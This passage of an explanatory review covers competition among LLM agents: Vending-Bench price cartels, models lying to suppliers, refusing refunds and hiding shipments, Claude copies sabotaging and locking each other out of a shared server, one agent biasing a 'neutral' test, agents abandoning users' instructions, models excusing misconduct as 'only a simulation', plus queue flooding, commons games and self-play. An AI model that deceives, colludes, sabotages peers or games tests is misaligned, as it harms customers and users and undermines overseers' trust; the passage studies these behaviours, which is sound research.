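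The table sets the two scores side by side and includes the round that followed in September, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| **July** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| **September** | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
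| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Every model tested both alone and in the Arena earned less when it had rivals, and the models that earned more alone didn't always earn more in the Arena. Opus 5 earned about $1,560 more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each worked alone, but about $400 less when they competed. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also switched order, though only $164 separated them in the Arena.

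Opus 5 broke the most truces in the Arena and lost. If a reader mixed up the scores and thought it had won with $11,182, the lesson would seem to be that the most ruthless agent gets rich.

### September without cartels

None of the three models colluded in September. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It joined no cartels in four games, whereas Opus 5 had joined them in all six of its games. If the two models were equally likely to collude, this split would occur about once in 210 tries. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, which may have invited it to collude less often, but its repeated refusals suggest that the model itself was less willing to collude.

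The three agents together had an average of $26,554 at the end of a game, compared with about $17,600 for the three in July. This shows that agents can do well in the Arena without cartels. It doesn't prove that cartels lose money, because these agents were mostly newer and better models than the ones in July.

However, they were not honest with their suppliers. On day 6 of one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier and not received. The new supplier matched that price. In another run, the agent lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented them as the prices of a distributor that had supplied it for months and had just closed. It had dealt with the real supplier for about three weeks.

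Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and set a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Because models often recall prices incorrectly, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule probably misses some lies, but it keeps honest mistakes out of the count.

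### Whether misconduct was needed to win

An agent that refuses a refund keeps the money. Over six Arena games in July, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and won. If Opus 5 had refunded as much as Sol, it would have paid about $108 more per game and finished with an average of roughly $6,900 instead of $7,000. Refusing refunds therefore saved it about 1.5% of its final balance and didn't change the ranking.

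That answers the question for refunds but not for misconduct in general, because Sol proposed a price floor and immediately broke it. GPT-5.5 is a better example. It never joined a cartel and it quoted accurate prices to suppliers, yet it finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in one Arena contest and ahead of Fable 5 in another.

Staying out of a cartel can be profitable, as it was for the sellers that priced just below a rival in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. Staying out may also have helped GPT-5.5 against two rivals that were willing to collude.

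The top solo results show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, earned 7% less. Lower in the table, a model that lied earned more than one that didn't. Opus 4.7, which lied and bargained hard, averaged $10,937, while GPT-5.5, which did neither, averaged $7,524.

A single lie can save an agent money. Opus 5.5 got 35 cents, or 26%, off the price of a soda by inventing a quote, just after honest bargaining had failed to get the same discount elsewhere. An agent doesn't need to cheat to win, but one that learns from its results could still learn to cheat. Andon Labs could measure the overall value of lying by running the same model with and without a filter that blocks false quotes, then comparing the balances.

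### Few games and a single goal

Each result comes from only a few runs, largely because a simulated year is expensive. A year with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, so six solo runs cost nearly $2,900. A year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810.

The rankings are less certain than they look in the tables because the samples are small. On the leaderboard, Opus 5's average has a margin of ±$2,094 and GPT-5.6 Sol's has a margin of ±$1,338, so the $1,560 gap between them could easily be luck. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games, but one of three equally good agents would win at least three of four games a third of the time. Its lead of more than $2,400 over both rivals is somewhat better evidence that it is the strongest of the three.

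Other researchers can't easily add more runs. As of May 2026, Andon Labs had not published the code, according to elizaOS, an open-source project that wrote its own version of the original Vending-Bench from the paper. Most of the evidence about how the models behaved comes from examples that Andon Labs chose from millions of words of text. These examples show what the models did at least once, but the counts of cartels and truces are more useful for judging how often they did it.

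A second objection is that the agents were following their prompt. Opus 4.6's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and the current prompt still specifies that nothing else will count. Few owners would want a shop manager to take this instruction literally, but a model cannot check what the owner would think of a cartel.

This explains part of the conduct but not the differences between models. In the same five games, under the same rules, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 accepted them and GPT-5.5 turned them down. A model can evidently behave well even when its prompt rewards only money. No one has tested whether adding one sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to obey competition law, would have stopped the other models from colluding. Bans of this kind worked in one of the pricing experiments and failed in another.

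Nobody in the simulation punished the agents for anything. When an agent reported a rival, the management replied that it had received the report and might act on it, but it never did. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard profit target may learn from this that complaints and ethical limits don't affect the outcome.

Enforcement would probably have mattered to Opus 4.8. Before joining one cartel, it checked whether another agent might report it and decided that the rules allowed price coordination. It turned down another scheme as risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that it behaved well out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude because it thought collusion was wrong. An agent that behaves well out of fear might be safe only in a market with an alert regulator. Real regulators also miss a lot, so a market with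 no enforcement is a reasonable, if extreme, test case.

### Agents that know it is a simulation

The most serious objection is that the agents may have known that no real customer would lose money. If so, their behavior may not show how they would run a real business, just as a person who bluffs and betrays allies in a board game may be honest at work.

Andon Labs accepts much of this. After testing Opus 4.6, the company's researchers wrote that models can misbehave when they believe they are in a simulation, and that Claude had probably realised it was in one. The company is more definite about Fable 5, which reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs thinks the model often used this awareness to excuse conduct it had already recognised as wrong. The company also warns against reading too much into a single test.

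Yet awareness did not remove every restraint. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, though it could have used the same excuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, since fraud is easier to spot than a mild lie or a quiet agreement on prices. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. When Opus 4.8 had this suspicion, it sometimes wondered what penalties the designers had programmed and held back. This kind of test could therefore overstate or understate how much an agent would cheat in a real shop, and the direction of the error may differ between models.

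Even if a model misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation, it could wrongly decide that it is in one and cheat real people. It has to judge from text alone, and a real vending machine business run by email looks much like a simulated one.

Agents that compete in real markets would give a direct answer. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from several companies invent and run online businesses, and the model whose business makes the most profit wins. By December 2026 the benchmark's page showed 15 businesses. Ten had sold nothing, the other five had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 had lost money. The businesses also sell different things, so they have had few customers to compete for and little reason to fix prices.

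## Conflicts over shared machines, queues and bandwidth

Vending machine businesses compete through prices, but agents can also compete for resources that nobody is selling. Two coding agents may need the same server, or a hundred scheduling programs may need the next place in a queue. Without prices to allocate these resources, the agents have to take turns, agree on shares or fight over access.

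### Three agents and one program

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model translate one Python program, each into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

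All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the other two out. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but also that an endless fight could make the service unusable.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

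| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent locked the others out |
| **Passivity** | All but one agent gave up and refused to take part |
| **Truce** | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| **Unsettled** | The conflict was still going when time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

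Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 was not peaceful throughout. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. On a real company's server, even a short lockout could interrupt the service. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly.

Many truces began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent praised its peers' integrity, then wrote, "I behaved badly".

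In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two accepted defeat. This ended the conflict, but two agents had dropped their users' instructions without asking them. Handing the question back to the users was a better way to end the conflict, because the choice of language was theirs.

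Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but does not say how common such conflicts are. All the agents were Claude models, so the results don't show how agents from different companies would treat each other.

### A flooded queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so it's unclear how much work was lost.

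Each agent has a good reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts one request a second, chosen at random:

| Requests per second | Share of places for agent 1 | Total requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| **All ten agents send 1** | 10% | 10 |
| **Agent 1 sends 30, the others send 1** | 77% | 39 |
| **All ten agents send 30** | 10% | 300 |

Once everyone has switched, nobody gets more places than before, and the system must process thirty times as many requests. The kettle shops face the same kind of incentive.

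People would face this temptation too, but would probably react in more varied ways. Some would wait, some would complain and some wouldn't know how to automate their requests. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of a game-building experiment at Anthropic, 30 agents started together, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

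### Why copies get in each other's way

Suppose two copies each choose one of K options without communicating, and option k has probability pₖ. They choose the same one with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

This is 1 if the model always gives the same answer, and falls to its minimum of 1/K when every option is equally likely. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply this in *Theory of Scene* to two agents that have to collect eight balls, each taking a different ball at every step. The chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Changing the model or prompt can't raise this limit as long as both agents choose from the same probabilities.

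Real models don't choose evenly. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 LLMs to name things such as a city or a colour. Some were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, some for giving a different one, and some had no incentive either way. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same LLM, gave the same answer:

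| Incentive | People | Copies of one LLM |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 14% | 58% |
| **Match the partner** | 31% | 72% |
| **Differ from the partner** | 4% | 27% |

The models understood the task, since they gave the same answer much less often when they had a reason to differ, but they still did so almost seven times as often as people. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy made little difference, but telling it to write a long list of answers and pick one at random helped. Pairs of different LLMs also gave the same answer less often than pairs of copies, though still more often than people.

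Collision rates varied widely between models. When two copies of a model were supposed to make different choices, Gemma3-27B collided 93% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 11%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar pattern in one-shot games. Models that knew they were playing copies of themselves did well when they had to make the same choice, but several open-weight models did worse than the Nash equilibrium when they had to make different choices.

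### When the best model is too popular

Copying can even cancel the benefit of a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the minority game, in which each of 11 agents picks one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 point for a loss. A single Pro agent did 0.11 points per round better than the Flash-Lite agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did 0.33 points per round worse.

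Chong and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose each weaker agent leans towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If the stronger agents are a share f of the population, the average push towards the weaker agents' side is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, the weaker agents' side is the crowded one and the stronger agents tend to win. It reaches zero at f = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1). With the estimated values ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, that is a share of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11.

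The experiment had only one to three runs for each mix of agents, so the advantage of a single Pro agent could be due to chance. The loss with six Pro agents is larger and appeared in both runs. It doesn't prove that the Pro agents were outguessing the others, because any six agents with a shared habit would often form a majority of the 11 agents and lose.

Copies of an agent could use private random numbers to make different choices. Giving every agent such a number each round made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of the three mixes where this could be measured, but didn't restore their advantage. The agents' choices show that they seldom followed the number. A program that makes the random choice for the agent would be more reliable, and Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, recommend this kind of combination of agent and program.

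In one experiment, three or four LLM agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If three agents shared a resource that could serve one, and each requested it with probability ⅓, the system would overload only 26% of the time.

That comparison makes the agents look worse than they were, because Mori and Johnson told them to maximise their own payoff rather than to protect the system. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room and for staying out when there was an overload. With three agents and one unit, the equilibrium for self-interested agents is to request half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that rate. The larger models exceeded it, but Mori and Johnson also varied the prompts and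 other settings, so model size may not be the reason for the difference.

Using different models doesn't always help either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that when a resource was scarce, groups of diverse models that learned from experience overloaded it more than independent coin flips did. But identical agents that learned did worst, so diversity still reduced the damage among learning agents. The models were tiny by current standards, and a formula turned their predictions into actions, so the study is weak evidence of how a modern LLM would reason in this situation.

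### Bidding for bandwidth

One way to discourage a flood of requests is to charge for them, as in the bidding game that Yao and colleagues used. In the game's general form, agent i bids xᵢ for part of a resource with capacity C and earns

πᵢ = Uᵢ(C · xᵢ/X) − xᵢ,

where X is the sum of all bids and Uᵢ is what its part is worth to it. As in the queue above, an agent's share depends on how much it asks for compared with everyone else, but here asking costs money.

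If two agents each value the whole resource at V and lose c for every unit they bid, each bids V/(4c) in equilibrium. With V = 2 and c = 1, as before, each bids 0.5. If c were 0.01, each would bid 50. The agents probably lost almost nothing by sending requests to Anthropic's queue, so the loss gave them little reason to stop.

Yao and colleagues found that agents tend to cooperate if they are playing for their total over many rounds and know that everyone can gain. Their second game, about production quantities, shows how this can develop. It is a version of the Cournot game, with the payoff

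πᵢ = bᵢxᵢ − xᵢX,

where xᵢ is an agent's output, X is total output and bᵢ measures how valuable production is to the agent. With two agents and b = 15, each produces 5 in equilibrium and earns 25. If both produced 3.75, they would earn 28.1 each.

Both agents started with an output of 5. In the second round agent 1 cut its output to 4, which reduced its profit to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. Agent 1 then cut to 3.75. Agent 2 followed by cutting to 4, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75.

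Yao and colleagues then took control of the rival to see how agent 1 would react. When the rival raised its output to 5.625, agent 1 raised its own to 5. When the rival cut its output to 2.5 as a kind of apology, agent 1 returned to 3.75. Near the end of the game, agent 1 became more selfish, producing 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the last round.

To explain this, Yao and colleagues suppose that an agent acts as if it were maximising

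Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ × (others' estimated payoffs) − (γᵢ/2) × (sum of squared differences between its action and others' actions).

The weight θ represents trust, or how much the agent values the others' payoffs. The weight γ represents a preference for everyone doing the same thing, which Yao and colleagues connect with fairness. In their account, θ falls when a rival takes too much, when the agent can't see what individual rivals do, and as the game nears its end. A rival's greed raises γ, which leads the agent to match the rival's higher output. If matching would reduce the agent's own payoff too much, γ drops to zero. Yao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why agents that valued the resource very differently suddenly stopped cooperating.

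The model is a useful description, but the evidence for it is weak. An agent's output in a round is a single number, which isn't enough to determine two weights. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by setting one weight to zero in their examples. Their rule for θ also conflicts with their data. Under the rule, θ can't be larger than the fraction of rounds that remained after the previous one, so it could be at most 0.6 in the fifth round of a ten-round game, but they calculate a value of 1 from the agents' output in that round.

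Self-interest could explain much of the same behaviour, just as it can lead two patient shops to keep their prices high. It would also lead agents to stop cooperating in the last round, when a rival can no longer respond. The agents mentioned fairness in their written reasoning, but such reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused a choice.

Yao and colleagues' best evidence for fairness comes from games with more than two agents. An agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the total, so it shouldn't matter who contributed what. Yet when the agents could see only the total, they acted erratically and did not cooperate. This may also be because they couldn't tell cooperative rivals from exploitative ones, and so couldn't follow the prompt's advice about them.

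### A lake that can run out of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of this kind. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third catch empties the lake. Taking 10 tons a month for a year gives the agents 120 tons each, while emptying the lake at once gives them 20 each.

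Most 2024 models still failed to sustain the resource. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across this scenario and two similar ones about grazing and pollution. Many smaller models used it up in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3%.

Groups lasted four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. They interpret this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable limit, which many models were bad at working out, so part of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

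More recent models do better in some versions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of four equal agents kept a shared fund going in every run with GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3, but in only 40% of runs with o4-mini. This game is easier than GovSim because each agent also receives an equal share of the value of whatever is left in the fund. An agent that takes another 3 dollars gains 1 point but loses 0.75, so it has little reason to take more.

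When Borah let one agent move last and take any amount, GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to 0%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. Newer models are therefore not always more restrained. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies, in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in the fishery could write laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the year in 75% of runs with groups that could make laws, compared with 52.5% of runs with groups that could only talk. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

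When the lake could not feed all five agents, the rate was 2.5% with laws and 0% without. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member but voted down nearly all of them. A starting reserve of 100 units in a common treasury raised the rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared out the reserve instead of arguing over who had to leave.

### Why some agents share and others fight

These experiments differ in whether agents can talk, what they know about each other and whether they can all get what they want:

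| Setting | Communication | What agents know about the others | Can all succeed? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewriting a program** | Only what agents improvise | Nothing at first | No | Sabotage, then a truce with the newest models |
| **Job queue** | None in the flooded runs | Not reported | If they take turns | Flood of requests |
| **Bidding game, two agents** | None | Each other's bids | Yes | Low bids, with a prompt that suggests them |
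| **Bidding game, more agents** | None | Only the total | Yes | Erratic bids |
| **GovSim fishery** | Monthly discussion | Each other's catches | Yes | Depends on the model |

The evidence is clearest for communication, because Piatti and colleagues ran the same game with and without it. Without discussion, their four most successful models overused the resource 22% more. Most messages were negotiations, and in most conversations the agents agreed on limits the resource could sustain.

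But agents can coordinate without messages if they share a rule. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with a version of GovSim that allowed no discussion, ordinary agents lasted an average of about 3 of the 12 months, while agents using the researchers' own reasoning scheme lasted about 10. The scheme has each agent work out whether a task calls for joining the others, dividing the work or taking turns, and then use its public label, such as A0 or A1, to find its own part. The labels let copies choose different parts without relying on chance. As in the bidding game, though, the prompt provided much of the solution.

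Communication isn't always enough, either, as the simultaneous betrayals in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma show.

Knowing what the others are doing, and why, seems to matter more than knowing who they are. Ballestero and colleagues' models hardly benefited from learning that their partner was a copy of themselves. In the bidding game, cooperation depended on seeing individual bids. The coding agents at first mistook the others' work for an attack, and many stopped fighting once they understood that the others had different instructions.

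The coding agents had such a hard time partly because their goals couldn't be shared. Agents competing for fish or bandwidth can each take less and still get something. But a program can't be entirely in Rust and entirely in Go, so at least two agents had to give up what they had been told to do. Talking wouldn't change that, although it could lead them to ask a person sooner.

None of this explains why Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 behaved so differently in the same experiment. Anthropic suspects that the older models were worse at considering the others' goals, but newer models also differ from older ones in training and general ability.

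Researchers could separate these influences by changing one feature of the coding experiment at a time. Anthropic could tell the agents about each other at the start in one version, give them a message board in another, and assign each a separate part of the program in a third. If the first version prevented most of the sabotage, companies could avoid many such conflicts just by telling each agent who else is working on the same machine.

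## Games as tests, and training models to win

Competing agents are easier to compare in a game than on a shared server, because the rules determine who won and researchers can repeat a match thousands of times. Developers can also train a model on games by rewarding it for the moves that led to a win.

### What a rating leaves out

Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. If the first player's rating is D points higher, its expected share of wins is

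1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports ratings from GDPval-AA, which ranks models through blind comparisons of their work on office tasks. Opus 4.8's rating was about 121 points above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−121/400)), or about two thirds. In chess, ratings change after each game according to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 20, a favourite with the same two-thirds chance of winning would gain 20 × (1 − ⅔) ≈ 6.7 points for a win and lose about 13.3 for a loss.

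This rating applies only to office work. In the vending machine contest, where the models had to deal with each other, Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5.

Elo also assumes that strength is a single number, so that a player who does well against one opponent should do well against others. Games between language models can break this assumption badly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained three versions of a small model, each on a different game. They then tested all three on Pig, a dice game that none had practised, in which players decide when to stop rolling:

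| Game the model had trained on | Wins against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Wins against the other two versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Poker** | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| **Negotiation** | 98.6% | 1.1% |
| **Noughts and crosses** | 97.6% | 56.7% |

Based on the results against Gemini, the Elo formula predicts fairly close matches among the three, with the favourite winning at most two thirds of the time. But the negotiation version lost almost every game. Scores near 100% against a weak opponent are little help in predicting who would win against a strong one.

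A rating also averages over time. If an agent wins the first five of ten matches and loses the last five because its opponent has learned its habits, it has the same record as an agent that won every other match. To see rivals adapt, researchers have to look at the order of the results and at what each agent changed.

### Tanks, werewolves and bargaining

Game benchmarks for LLM agents often leave little room for such adaptation. In the tank game that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, the tests become harder over seven stages:

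| Stage | Players | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | One agent | Reach a base |
| **2** | One agent | Reach a base among tanks that move and shoot at random |
| **3** | Two partners | Destroy an enemy base and protect their own |
| **4** | Two opponents | Destroy each other's base |
| **5** | Two teams of two | Destroy the other team's base |
| **6** | Four opponents | Defeat the other three, with temporary alliances allowed |
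| **7** | Four teams of two | Defeat the other teams, with temporary alliances allowed |

The sixth stage is the most interesting for studying rivalry, because two agents can join forces against a third before turning on each other. But the model under test controls only one of the four tanks. The fixed reference model, the small Yi-1.5-9B, controls the other three.

This reference model could barely play, so it would be a poor ally and an easy target. In the first two stages it moved an average of 1.9 units towards the base, compared with 1.2 for random moves and 12.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score also counts only hits, with five points for a base and one for a tank, so it doesn't show whether an agent made an alliance, kept it or broke it at the right moment.

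Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, included two tasks with conflicting goals among their six. One is bargaining over shared resources, and the other is Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Three of the models they tested got these task scores:

| Model | Bargaining | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters** | 72.8 | 12.6 |
| **Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters** | 72.1 | 19.8 |
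| **Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters** | 73.2 | 36.3 |

The Werewolf scores differ widely, while the bargaining scores are almost the same. The bargaining scoring is probably too coarse, though the small model may bargain as well as the large ones. An LLM grades the bargaining with a rubric, while fixed rules score Werewolf. When Bergemann and colleagues calculated each side's share directly from the agreed price, they found large differences between models.

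Zhu and colleagues also give each group a coordination score, based on an LLM's ratings of its communication and planning. A high score doesn't guarantee a good result, even when the agents are on the same team. On a building task in the video game Minecraft, the larger Llama 3.1 model scored 75.0 for coordination but 0.2 for the task. The score is even harder to interpret in Werewolf, because a traitor who communicates well is one who lies convincingly.

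Both benchmarks used models from 2024 or earlier, so their rankings are only of historical interest. Their scoring problems would remain with better models.

### Debating under threat of removal

Researchers can also use a contest to study how rivalry changes agents' behavior, regardless of who wins. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, the debaters were told in their prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". Their payoffs therefore conflicted, unlike in ordinary debates, where the agents help one user get a better answer.

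The main group consisted of four leading models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They worked on factual questions that need a lot of searching, open research questions and short persuasive essays on social issues. Another language model rated each contribution for four kinds of behaviour:

- puffery, or exaggerated claims about one's own work
- an incendiary tone
- aggressiveness towards other debaters
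- sycophancy, or flattery of the judge or the other debaters

The over-competition score in the next table reflects these ratings. The last column gives accuracy for the factual questions and, for the other tasks, how well web search results supported the agents' claims.

| Task | Condition | Over-competition | Accuracy or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** | Ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.24 |
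| | Threat of removal | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| **Research questions** | Ordinary debate | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Threat of removal | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| **Persuasive essays** | Ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| | Threat of removal | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The threat more than quadrupled over-competition on the two open-ended tasks, and factuality fell by about half or more. The effect was smaller on factual questions, perhaps because boasting is less useful when there is a right answer. Groups of ten models behaved similarly.

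These effects are large, but the prompt changed several things at once. It announced a single winner, mentioned an evaluator who would choose a proposal, and threatened the loser with removal. The agents might have boasted just as much if they had only been competing for a prize. Testing a prompt with a winner but no removal would show how much the threat matters.

The fair judge commented after every round and scored each proposal on criteria such as correctness, clarity and novelty. To explain why this reduced over-competition, the paper describes an agent's reward as

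λ₁ × success at the task + λ₂ × success against the others,

and suggests that the judge's comments shift weight from λ₂ to λ₁. A simpler explanation is that the agents wanted to win just as much but had learned how. Without a judge, they had to guess what would impress the evaluator, and boasting was a reasonable guess. Once a judge gave points for correctness, a correct answer was the better way to win.

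The results with a biased judge partly support this. The judge praised certain agents regardless of what they wrote, and several models responded with much more flattery. But those models also became less aggressive and incendiary, so any judge may have some calming effect. Letting the agents vote on the worst proposal also helped, although their votes became more aggressive and strategic over the rounds.

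Agents that behaved more politely did not always give better answers. With the fair judge, accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The paper suggests that the judge made the agents agree too early and discouraged the speculative guesses needed for a hard search.

The agents' own explanations are of little help in finding the cause, because they changed with the reported outcome. After each debate, the researchers told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked each time what had made it compete so hard. When told it had won, o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time, compared with 86% when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 changed in the opposite direction, from 42% to 2%.

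### A model that plays against itself

Training a model to compete can also make it better at tasks that involve no opponent. In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game. The winning side receives a reward of 1 and the losing side −1, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. The opponent improves along with the model, so the game never becomes too easy.

Liu and colleagues applied this to noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

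| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base** | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| **Octothinker-8B-Base** | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first has an advantage, so a win in that role is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the rewards for each role in each game and subtract it from the result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning and replied with little more than a move.

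Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to reason at length and finish with a clear answer. The three models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that already had this training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Training on the poker game alone also raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games, so the choice of games may not matter much.

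Liu and colleagues' more specific explanation is that the model transfers habits of reasoning from games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in its games and its answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model considered a problem case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics answers. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers. The habits became more common as the scores rose, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

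The type of opponent mattered. Training against random moves failed, and training against a fixed model helped less than self-play. A copy trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games against that model to winning 62.5%, while the self-play model, which faced its own recent versions, won 51–52% throughout. The self-play model still improved more on the reasoning tests, even though its win rate barely changed.

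This is good evidence that models learn from playing an opponent that keeps improving, but weaker evidence that the competition itself helps. Two copies of a model might learn as much by solving increasingly hard puzzles together. Liu and colleagues suggest exploring cooperative games in future work.

The reasoning tests also don't measure whether the model became less honest. After self-play on all three games, it won 84.0% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash at Truth and Deception, a bluffing game, up from 49.6%. The standard assistant version of the same model won 75.5%, so most of that skill comes with ordinary training. Skill at bluffing in a game is also different from a tendency to lie to users. To find out whether one leads to the other, researchers would have to test the model's honesty outside games, both before and after self-play.

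### Training for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did look for dishonesty. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of the text. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the version they preferred and explained why.

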